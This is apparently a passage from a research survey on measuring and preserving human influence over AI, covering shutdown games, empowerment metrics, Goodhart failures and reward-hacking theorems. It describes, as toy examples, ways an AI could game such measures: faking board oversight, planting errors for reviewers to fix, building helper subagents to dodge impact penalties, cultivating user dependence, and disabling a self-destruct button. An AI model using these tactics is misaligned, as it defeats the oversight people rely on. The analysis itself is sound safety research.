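The AI does best by leaving the human in control of the switch. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is still better than going ahead as long as e is below 0.4. This threshold equals the probability that the plan is bad, as it always does when a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses. So the AI defers if the human is less likely to misjudge the plan than the plan is to be bad. An AI that has learned enough to be 99% sure of its plans defers only to people who err less than 1% of the time. The incentive to defer therefore weakens as the AI gets better, or even if it only becomes more confident.

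Clark reports another gap, which Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors noticed. An AI that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Clark accepts that the veto argument does not apply to an AI with well-founded uncertainty about its goal, and only conjectures that current training normally produces systems that are settled on their goals. Paul Christiano has argued the reverse, that training can make an AI's acceptance of correction stable.

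A different reply is to set conditions for safety that don't depend on what the AI believes about its goal. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, proves that in a class of models called shutdown games, an AI cannot harm its overseer if the AI is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Roughly, an obedient AI shuts down when told to, a cautious AI leaves behind nothing harmful, such as running copies of itself, when it shuts down, and a vigilant overseer asks for shutdown when it is needed.

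Designers can try to build obedience and caution into the AI, but vigilance is a property of the human overseer, and an AI can remove it through manipulation while remaining perfectly obedient. An influence floor based on Carey's conditions would therefore have to measure the overseer's vigilance as well as the switch. It would also guarantee only the absence of harm. The directors who approved a 20% budget are no worse off than if they had refused, but that budget is far from the one they wanted.

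### Empowerment

A veto covers one decision at a time. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is meant to cover everything a person could do. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions determine its future states. For a single choice, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, write it as the largest possible mutual information between the action a and the resulting state s′:

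> E = max I(a; s′)

Written out, the mutual information is

> I(a; s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

The sum runs over all actions and resulting states, and the maximum over all the ways the person might spread her choices among the actions. The term inside the logarithm compares how likely a state is after a particular action with how likely it is overall. If every action leads to the same state, these probabilities are equal and empowerment is 0.

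A person with four buttons, each of which reliably produces a different outcome, has 2 bits of empowerment. If she presses each button a quarter of the time, every outcome has an overall probability of 1/4 and a probability of 1 after its button is pressed, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Unreliable buttons lower the score. Two buttons that each produce the other's outcome 10% of the time give her about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for two reliable buttons.

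The formula doesn't depend on whether she knows what the buttons do. The essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that someone who receives a remote control for the universe, with no explanation of its buttons, is not particularly empowered. The four unlabelled buttons still score 2 bits, because the score reflects how the panel is wired. An AI required to keep the score at 2 bits or above could therefore comply by installing the panel and discarding the manual.

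The essay adds that formal measures of this kind may be unsuitable for an AI to optimise, and suggests also considering prediction. For example, an artist who can create a particular picture they have in mind has more power than someone who types prompts into an image generator and picks the best result, even if the generator can produce a wider range of pictures. Researchers have nonetheless built AI assistants whose objective is to increase a user's empowerment.

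### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham replace the wiring diagram with goals. They ask how likely a person would be to get what she wanted, for each thing she might want, given how she would really go about it. A goal g is a set of states of the world in which she would count it as attained. Her capability C for that goal, in a given state, is

> C = 1 if the goal already holds
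> C = γ × (expected C one step later) if it does not

and C is 0 if events have come to an end without the goal. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a later success count for less, so C is a discounted probability of reaching the goal. The expectation uses a model of how a person with that goal would behave, mistakes included, together with the AI's own policy. Her power I, in bits, combines all the goals:

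> I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice. They derive the formula's shape from axioms. Most of the axioms are technical, but five explain nearly all of that shape.

| Axiom | In words | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the list of capabilities matters, and not which goal each belongs to | Every goal has the same weight |
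| Unreachable goal invariance | Adding a goal the person has no chance of reaching changes nothing | A capability of 0 adds 0 |
| Reliability preference | Shifting some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | ζ is greater than 1 |
| Delay invariance | Discounting every goal alike does not change which state gives more power | C enters as a power, C^ζ |
| Composition additivity | Power over two unrelated situations adds up | The logarithm |

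Heitzig and Potham illustrate the preference for reliability with coin tosses in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the work. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different results in total, her capability for each result is 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum of the squared capabilities is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so she has 0 bits.

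A further condition, coverage, requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The current state then belongs to a goal that the person has already reached, which adds 1 to the sum and keeps her power from falling below zero.

Heitzig and Potham don't work through the remote control example, but their equations work well for it. The figures below assume that ζ = 2 and that γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and they count the current state as a goal. Someone who doesn't know what any of the buttons do presses one at random. Someone who knows what two of them do, and wants an outcome that neither produces, tries one of the other two.

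| What she knows | Capability for each outcome | Sum, with the current state | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four buttons | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.3 bits | 2 bits |
| Two buttons | 1, 1, ½, ½ | 3.5 | 1.8 bits | 2 bits |
| No buttons | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1.25 | 0.3 bits | 2 bits |

The metric rewards an AI for explaining the buttons. It also discourages padding menus with extra options, which would inflate a simple count of options. People make more mistakes as a menu grows, and for one standard model of human error, Heitzig and Potham calculate the number of options at which the gain from more choice balances the loss from more mistakes. That number is about six for moderately careful people (an error parameter of 2) and ζ = 2.

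The middle row of the table is less reassuring, because an AI under a floor of 1.8 bits can pass by explaining any two of the four buttons. Neutrality means the floor cannot specify which two, so the AI can explain the ones whose outcomes matter least to its own objective.

Neutrality causes a larger problem when choices differ in importance. Suppose the decisions are whether a nuclear power station keeps running, what colour to paint its canteen, and which font to use on its forms. Each decision has two options, so there are eight possible end states, and each counts as one goal. If humans decide about the reactor and the AI chooses the colour and the font, humans can reach two of the eight end states, so their power is log₂ (1 + 2), or about 1.6 bits. If humans instead choose the colour and the font while the AI decides about the reactor, they can reach four end states, and their power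 rises to log₂ (1 + 4), or about 2.3 bits.

These calculations are also illustrative, and a different list of goals would change the figures. If "the reactor runs", "the canteen is blue" and the like count as separate goals, the scores are 2.3 and 2.6 bits, and the canteen and the font still score higher. Because power over unrelated choices adds up, an AI can also raise the total indefinitely by adding trivial decisions, such as ten choices of paint, which give about 10 bits.

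Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the plain sum with one weighted by beliefs about what people really want, which would correct the ranking. But they designed the metric so that an AI would not have to know people's actual goals, which are hard to identify and keep changing. These weights would require the AI to estimate those goals.

The measure for a whole population combines everyone's power in a way that strongly protects the least powerful. At one setting, if two people have 1 bit of power each and one of them drops to 0, no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss. The measure is also anonymous, meaning that it doesn't depend on who holds the power. If an AI takes a regulator from 1 bit to 0 and a shareholder from 0 to 1, the total stays the same, even though the regulator may have been the only person able to stop the AI.

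Heitzig and Potham mention using the long-term total as a constraint, for instance by forbidding the AI to let it fall below its starting value. This would set a floor on human influence, but they warn that there may be no policy that satisfies it. They instead analyse an AI that pursues the total as its objective, but only softly, because their metric will "almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power. In simple models, this AI asks for confirmation before irreversible actions. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, it requires an order and one confirmation.

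Heitzig and Potham also concede several side effects. The AI would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, since its destruction would permanently reduce the power of people who rely on it. It might gain more power for itself than it gives to humans. It might also lead people to hold false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them with less power. For example, in a dilemma where everyone does better by cooperating, it could convince each person that the others will cooperate. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, because the AI would produce them only when doing so increases human power as measured by the metric. They suggest a penalty for misleading people in this way.

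This work is theoretical, with toy models and some admitted guesswork. It also depends on the AI's model of human behavior. If the AI wrongly models people as understanding the buttons, an unlabeled panel scores 2.3 bits again. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce such "convenient" but inaccurate models, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

### Complying only in the imagined case

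A measure of what people could do can fail even when the model behind it is accurate. It evaluates a hypothetical case, such as a person setting out to reach a certain goal, and that case may never arise. An AI that knows which case is evaluated could arrange for things to go well only in that case. Stuart Armstrong worked out an example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), using a measure of the AI's own power.

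The measure comes from attainable utility preservation, a method that Alex Turner developed to stop an AI from gaining too much power. It penalises the AI for changing how well it could achieve goals other than its own. In Armstrong's gridworld, a small world of squares, the AI is a robot that earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty compares how soon the AI could reach a red button, if it went straight there, with a baseline.

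The AI can build a helper robot from nearby parts and program it to do nothing while the AI heads for the red button, but to act as soon as the AI does anything else. The AI's power is measured as if it were heading for the button. The helper would do nothing in that case, so building it leaves the AI's measured power unchanged. In reality, the AI never goes near the button, so the helper is free to act.

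How free the helper is depends on the baseline. One version compares each action with doing nothing for a single step. Once the helper exists, the AI can do nothing forever, so the two sides of the comparison are identical, the penalty is always zero, and the helper is unrestricted. Another version compares the present with a world in which the AI had never acted. This restricts the helper somewhat, for example by keeping it off the red button, but the helper can still go through places where the AI would incur a penalty.

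Armstrong found that this second version limits losses of power much better than gains. Suppose the two robots have only one set of legs between them. If the AI gives the legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button, so its measured power falls and it is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by building a helper that obeys orders, but then it really has kept its power, since it could send the helper to the red button at any time.

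Turner replied by changing the goal in the formula, so that the penalty tracks how able the AI is to achieve its own objective. The AI then can't gain from a trick that leaves this ability unchanged, because the ability is what it would be trying to increase. He conceded that an AI can still exploit the comparison with doing nothing, and he basically agreed with Armstrong that the trouble comes from letting an AI restrict its own future actions. He expected somebody to solve this design problem, as had happened with earlier ones.

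Armstrong and Turner were discussing an AI's power over its surroundings, so applying their result to human power is an inference. The result partly supports an influence floor, because a floor limits losses of power, and that kind of limit held up better in the gridworld. But the AI there met the limit by keeping the ability to give an order it never intended to give. Humans might formally keep a similar ability, under conditions the AI has chosen.

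Suppose a floor requires that a board be able to achieve any of four goals, and the measure is calculated by assuming that the board agrees on one goal and orders it directly. The AI could obey every unanimous order and obstruct all the others. The board would score 2.3 bits, because each goal has a capability of 1 under that assumption, but directors who never agree unanimously would get nothing they ask for. Turner's change doesn't help much here, because it relies on knowing the AI's objective, which its designers wrote down, and nobody has written down the board's.

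### People who come to rely on the AI

In the examples so far, the humans stay the same while the AI works around them. But an AI that people talk to every day can also change how they decide. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only send messages to a person who is free to ignore them. The person follows the advice in a fraction ε of her decisions and acts as she otherwise would in the rest. The fraction changes over time:

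> next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. ε rises when someone checks a navigation app's directions at first, finds them usually right and stops checking. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the route alone, though she still wants to go to the same places.

Oberman defines a person's power as the value she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. If the adviser's possible messages include every action she might take anyway, raising ε can never increase this guarantee and usually lowers it.

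The adviser in the model receives approval from its user, and people who rely on it approve of it more. Each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly worse one that builds reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, the worse answer lowers approval by 0.1 in that round. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round, discounted by 5% a round. If the adviser gives the worse answer in the first round of a 15-round conversation, the later gains total 0.097, less than the 0.1 it lost. In a 16-round conversation they total 0.102, so the adviser that maximizes approval builds reliance in the longer conversation but never in the shorter one. Oberman's formulas imply that if the relationship never ends, the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows it in about 47% of her decisions.

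An inspector who checked the adviser on the first day would find no influence. Checking every message wouldn't help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was about to do anyway. Oberman proves that no single check at deployment can guarantee any limit on the loss below the maximum if it ignores how long the relationship will last. An outside cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee the person loses, and wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but neither restores what the person has already lost by following bad advice.

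The model is deliberately oversimplified. It leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks another route. It also assumes that reliance raises approval.

A person can have a great deal of power by Heitzig and Potham's metric and almost none by Oberman's definition. Suppose a driver obeys every instruction from a navigator that always takes her where she asks to go. Her power is high on Heitzig and Potham's metric because she can reach any destination she might choose, but low on Oberman's because the navigator could take her anywhere. Setting a minimum for Heitzig and Potham's metric would therefore permit complete dependence on a helpful AI. If the minimum applied to Oberman's measure instead, ordinary trust in a good adviser would count as a loss, although Oberman's overall index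 of disempowerment partly offsets this loss when the adviser helps.

That index judges the person's losses by the goals she had at the start. But an adviser may change what she wants as well as what she does, a possibility Oberman leaves to future work. Suppose she values a difficult task at 1 and an easy alternative at 0, and the adviser gradually persuades her that the easy one is just as good. By her new goals she has lost nothing, so a floor based on current goals would let the AI comply by persuading people to want whatever it was going to do. By her original goals she loses the full value of the difficult task each time she takes the easy option, even if she changed her mind for good reasons and would stand by the change. Designers can't tell from either set of goals whether the adviser informed her or manipulated her. They would also need to know how she came to change her mind.

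## What theorems about proxies imply for a floor

An AI under an influence floor has a reason to exploit errors in the measure only if it would give up less by doing so than by leaving people with real influence. How much real influence survives therefore depends on how much the AI would give up in each case, as a small invented model illustrates.

### The cheapest way to reach a threshold

Suppose M = T + F, where T is effective influence and F is faked influence, such as signatures on contracts that nobody has read. The AI must reach M ≥ t. Providing T reduces the AI's performance on its own objective by cT²/2, and faking F reduces it by dF²/2. Because of the squares, each unit reduces performance more than the one before. A few unread signatures are easy to collect, for instance, but a large number takes more effort to hide.

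One more unit of real influence costs the AI about cT, and one more unit of faked influence costs about dF. If these amounts differed, the AI could save by replacing some of the dearer kind with the cheaper kind, so at the lowest total cost cT = dF. It also has no reason to exceed the threshold, so F = t − T. Together these give cT = d(t − T), and therefore

> T = t × d / (c + d)

| Case | c | d | t | Real influence (T) | Faked influence (F) | Cost to the AI |
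|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 45 |
| Higher threshold | 9 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 180 |
| Cheaper faking | 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 | 9.89 | 4.9 |
| Both kinds cheaper | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Audits that make faking harder | 9 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 225 |

Doubling the threshold adds only 1 unit of real influence and 9 units of fake influence. To get 10 real units by raising the threshold alone, designers would have to set t at 100. That would cost the AI 4,500, ten times the cost of providing 10 real units and faking none.

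If a more capable AI can fake influence with a tenth of the effort, T falls from 1 to about 0.11. But the AI may also need less effort to give people real influence, since an AI that can write a misleading summary can presumably also write a clear one. If the effort needed for each falls by the same proportion, T doesn't change.

The squared terms make the model's estimate of T rather optimistic. If every unit of a given kind took the same effort, the AI would use only the easier kind, so T would be zero whenever faking was easier.

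### Paying for work that is hard to measure

Employers face a similar problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Their framework also covers effort to manipulate measures such as accounting figures. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying rewards for AI as a closely related problem.

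Suppose an employer pays a bonus of α for each unit of T + F, and the employee's costs are the same as before. The employee adds real work until cT = α and fakery until dF = α, so real work makes up d/(c + d) of the total, the same share as under a floor.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main results concern tasks that compete for an employee's attention. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the employer should make the bonus for the measured task, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. The model assumes that pay rises linearly with the measures, that measurement errors follow a bell curve, and that the employee dislikes risk.

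These results are about an employee who maximizes pay minus effort. The diversion of effort carries over to an AI that only has to reach a threshold, but the fixed wage doesn't carry over as well. A fixed wage works if employees do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, whereas an AI that pursues only U has no reason to preserve human influence once the floor is gone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer another remedy that is more useful here, which is for an employer who can't measure a task well to restrict the activities that compete with it, such as private business on company time. Designers of an influence floor could raise d by forbidding the contract-writing AI to write the summaries that directors rely on. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A company might have one AI draft contracts and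 another, with no stake in profit, brief the board.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant start with a regulator that permits only states in which the measure reaches a threshold. Their first two types of Goodhart failure therefore apply directly to a floor, even when no one maximizes the measure.

**Regressional** failure happens because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise it. Suppose real influence averages 50 across a company's possible policies, with a standard deviation of 10, and the auditors' errors average zero and have the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, policies that score 70 have an average real influence of only 60. No inexact measure avoids this, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest type to beat, because designers who know the size of the errors can correct for them. To get an average of 70,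 they would require a score of 90. This correction works only if the AI's choice has nothing to do with the errors.

In **extremal** failure, selection leads to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. A floor can fail this way even though the AI has no reason to push M beyond t, because the AI still pushes U as far as it can. Suppose researchers have found that, in companies with 20 contracts a month, boards that query a quarter of the contracts have usually read the rest. An AI that finds it profitable to sign 400 a month could prompt queries about 100 of them and get the usual score of one quarter, though nobody had read the other 300.

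**Causal** failure happens when designers intervene on something that accompanies influence without causing it. Boards that really control their companies may hold long meetings because disagreements take time. If designers require three-hour meetings, they will get longer meetings without more disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mistake with text. Good answers are often longer because they contain more information, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. A modest threshold doesn't help, because the requirement itself breaks the link between the measure and influence.

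**Adversarial** failure requires an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known case is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. If a floor requires reviewers to correct at least 5% of drafts, the AI could meet it by inserting spelling mistakes into 5% of drafts. If the AI instead received a bonus for each correction, it would insert mistakes into every draft. The floor leads to fewer inserted mistakes than the bonus, but the corrections are just as worthless.

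Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a way to exploit a measure without changing any scores. Suppose auditors overrate proposals that include a daily dashboard, and the company adopts whichever proposals score well. The AI can attach its preferred supplier to proposals with dashboards and a rival to proposals without them. Both suppliers appear equally often across all the proposals, but the AI's favourite appears in most of the ones the company adopts.

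Past data are a poor guide to adversarial failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the patterns it found may break down once models can manipulate the proxy, which the models in its experiments were too weak to do.

### Rare but very large errors

How much harm errors in a measure do depends on how large they can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the measure as the goal plus an independent error. They study what happens to the goal, among cases whose measured score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises.

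The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, or how often extreme values occur. Human height has light tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, while wealth has heavy tails, since some people are thousands of times richer than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when pushing the measure higher eventually stops helping the goal, and strong Goodhart when it eventually harms the goal.

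| Goal | Error | Average goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising, though the measure very slowly becomes less informative |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential (light tail) | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Rises, then falls back to the level without any selection |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal | Keeps rising |

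In the third row, a case with a poor goal value can pass only if its error is large. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed to pass, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. Among the cases that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to those with the worst goal values.

Something similar happens in an example where the measure makes a few huge errors. Suppose there are 1,000 possible policies, with real influence evenly spread between 0 and 10. The measure is accurate for 990 of them. It overstates influence by 100 points for the other 10, whose real influence is also evenly spread over that range.

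| Threshold | Accurately scored policies that pass | Overstated policies that pass | Average real influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 495 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 99 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A stricter floor helps up to a point, after which it mostly removes the accurately scored policies.

The AI chooses the policy with the highest U among those that pass, so these averages, which would apply if it chose at random, don't describe the outcome. If providing more real influence lowers U, the AI will pick the overstated policy with the least real influence, about 0.5, at every threshold in the table. A floor should therefore be judged by the lowest T among the policies that pass.

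El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimization of the measure as a threshold that rises without limit, whereas a floor stays at one value of t. Their results still suggest how strict a floor can safely be. With heavier-tailed errors, they suggest selecting at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of cases, where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. If ρ is 0.99, that share is 14%. A floor that only 1% of policies pass would need a correlation of about 0.99995. With bell-curve errors and ρ = 0.99, their corresponding formula allows a floor that only about one policy in fifty billion passes.

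It isn't obvious which tails an influence measure has. The share of contracts with signatures can't exceed 100%, so its error is bounded. But the error can still be as large as the scale allows, as it is when a board signs everything unread. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power in bits has no such upper limit.

### Errors that are largest where influence is lowest

The assumption that errors are independent of the goal is doubtful for an influence floor, because an AI has more to fake when it has left people with less influence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and change the terminology. In their benign case, the measure becomes uninformative among high scores, but the goal keeps rising. In the weak case, the goal's average value stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

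If goal and error both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average goal among scores above a high threshold m is approximately

> m × (a + k) / (a + b + 2k)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and k is their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be larger where the goal is lower. With a = 4, b = 1 and k = 0, raising the threshold by one point raises the average goal by 0.8. With k = 1 the average rises by 0.71, and with k = −1 it rises by 1. Negative dependence therefore helps in this case, and the result remains benign.

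Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the error. If an AI can fake influence much more freely than it can provide it, the error probably varies more than the goal. With a = 1, b = 4 and k = −1.5, the same formula gives −0.25, so each extra point on the threshold goes with a quarter-point loss of real influence.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the goal can't fall below zero, and errors tend to be larger when the goal is lower. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls towards zero, which is worse than with independent errors, where it only fell back to where it started. A lighter tail makes the fall steeper in this example. If the error has a tail exponent of 3, raising a high threshold tenfold cuts the average goal about a hundredfold. With an exponent of 4, which means a lighter tail, it cuts it about a thousandfold. This is only one constructed example,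 and they don't analyse heavy-tailed goals.

Such dependence can arise without deception if an AI changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm and scored it with a measure that underestimated how strongly past content would shape the user's preferences. Across 100,000 settings, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The best setting gave a satisfaction of 56,539, but the setting that scored highest on the measure gave only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this evidence suggestive, not compelling. A measure of influence that assumes people's preferences are fixed could fail in a similar way.

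In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimization becomes harmful, because the true goal has no exact mathematical description and so the tail of the error is unknown. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. Their argument concerns everything a developer might want from an AI. Effective influence is a narrower goal, and people can at least test parts of it, for example by checking whether reviewers refuse bad proposals.

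### Leaving something out of the measure

A measure can also be incomplete even if it is accurate about everything it includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a world with several attributes that people value, such as the diversity of content on a website and the well-being of its users. Limited resources force trade-offs among these attributes, and the AI's objective includes only some of them.

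"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the AI could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources for something its objective rewards. The proof assumes that people's utility, the AI's objective and the use of resources all rise continuously with the relevant attributes.

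A second theorem gives conditions under which people's utility eventually falls below any given level. Large enough changes in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, as they tend to be when returns diminish, and at least one attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. In a recommender system with four valued attributes, utility rises at first and then drops below its starting level, whichever two the objective includes.

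Both theorems are about an AI that increases an incomplete proxy as far as it can. An AI under a floor does this to U rather than M, and U usually leaves out human influence altogether, so the first argument still applies. Suppose an AI divides 100 staff hours a month among its own projects, the directors' reading time and independent advice for the directors. If the floor requires 20 hours of reading, the AI will allocate exactly 20 to reading, none to advice and 80 to its projects.

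The harm this does depends on how the parts of influence combine. If reading and advice each give the directors some influence separately, they lose only what the advice would have added. But if the directors can't spot a bad contract without independent advice, their 20 hours of reading may be worthless. Designers who can't measure every part should at least measure the ones the others depend on.

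Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to require the AI to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, which lets people write a proxy whose gains are real. But the list of attributes to protect would be large and partly unknown. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees some improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources, the attributes differ in importance, and the world changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

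The second remedy is somewhat circular for an influence floor, because people must still have enough influence to notice what M leaves out and to revise M. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this and say that the AI must not hinder people's ability to adjust its objective.

### When a proxy cannot mislead

The strictest test of a proxy is whether raising its score can ever make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. Suppose a robot can clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of them is unhackable. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

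This standard becomes very hard to meet once an AI can randomize. Here are three policies for the contract-writing AI, plus a coin toss between two of them, with made-up scores:

| Policy | Measure (M) | Effective influence (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass the board | 0 | 0 |
| Have the board sign drafts unread | 9 | 2 |
| Have the board review every draft | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin between bypassing and full review | 5 | 5 |

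M and T rank the first three policies in the same order, but M ranks unread signatures above the coin toss and T ranks them below it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the AI can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, such disagreements are unavoidable unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does or one of the two is constant. The result also holds among policies whose proxy score is within any fixed margin of the best, so even a very high floor does not remove the disagreements.

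The proof assumes that the number of states and actions is finite and that both quantities are sums of rewards for what happens. Effective influence may not fit that form, because it depends partly on decisions that people did not make.

More importantly, Skalse and colleagues' test for unhackability doesn't determine whether a proxy supports a useful floor. Unhackability concerns an AI that tries to increase the proxy, whereas a floor has to exclude policies with low T. If only the first three policies are available, M is unhackable, but under a floor of 9 the AI can still choose unread signatures, which leave T at 2. If the AI can mix those three policies in any proportion, M is hackable, but a floor of 9.5 ensures that T is at least 6. The worst policy that passes is an even mixture of unread signatures and full review.

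They describe their definition as arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker standard. Given a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this standard and proves that its repaired rewards meet it under its theorem's conditions. These results also concern maximization, but comparing outcomes with a reference policy suits a floor well. Designers could ask whether people have at least as much effective influence as they had before the AI arrived.

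### When a floor may hold

The theorems don't rule out floors that work, and one favourable case is a floor that barely binds. In the cost model with c = 9, suppose each unit of real influence also earns the AI a benefit of 81, because directors catch expensive mistakes. Without a floor, the AI would choose T = 9. A floor of 10 raises T to 9.1, and the AI fakes the remaining 0.9. If the cost of faking falls to a tenth, T is still just above 9. Most of the influence survives because the AI benefits from it, so the level of real influence doesn't depend much on the quality of the measure.

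Light-tailed errors help too, even against an AI that searches for them. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest is typically about 3 standard deviations among a thousand policies and about 5 among a million, so designers could add a safety margin to the threshold. If instead the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, the largest is typically around 10 among a thousand policies and 100 among a million, so a margin that is safe for one system may be far too small for a successor that searches more policies. In either case, an AI that can create new errors, and not just find existing ones, could defeat the margin.

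Limiting the search can also protect people from rare errors in the measure. In the example with 1,000 policies, an AI that examines 20 at random has an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten that the measure overstates. If it examines 500, the chance is 99.9%.

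## Simulations and trained models

Experiments can show whether trained systems find the solutions that are possible according to theorems about proxies. Researchers have trained AI assistants to increase a measure of human influence and, much more often, to win human approval. Most results so far come from very small simulated worlds.

### Training assistants on empowerment

In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which measures in bits how much someone's actions determine what happens next. Empowerment is hard to compute, so, as Heitzig and Potham explain, Du's team instead measured how widely the person's end points vary if the person moves at random. This substitute can be high even when the person has little control, since someone on a slippery floor would also end up in many different places. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues trained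 a model to approximate empowerment more directly. Neither method required the assistant to know what the person wanted, and both groups worked mainly with simple grids and games.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. They reasoned that a programmer typing routine code exercises little influence, because anyone could predict what comes next. Their method cuts off each human-written program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following words are. The assistant then learns to supply the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

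Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the next four words have probabilities of 90%, 90%, 80% and 30%. The running product is 90%, 81%, 65% and 19%, so the assistant learns to stop after three words and let the programmer choose the fourth.

Eighteen people compared this assistant with a strong alternative and preferred it 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. When another language model was used to simulate the programmer, the trained assistants raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a baseline.

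This is encouraging, though the study was small and the assistant had little opportunity to exploit the measure. It learned to imitate text that people had written, so it never tried out different behaviours to see which scored best. Predictable text can also be important. For example, a default setting for how long to keep customers' data may be very predictable and still matter a great deal to the program's owners.

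### Disempower-Grid

An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds, to measure how often this happens.

Each world is a 5×5 grid with walls and boxes. It contains a user, a bystander, and an assistant that serves only the user. Simple route-planning programs control the user and the bystander. Each heads for a goal square, earns a point for reaching it, and then gets a new goal elsewhere. Boxes block both of them, and only the assistant can move boxes.

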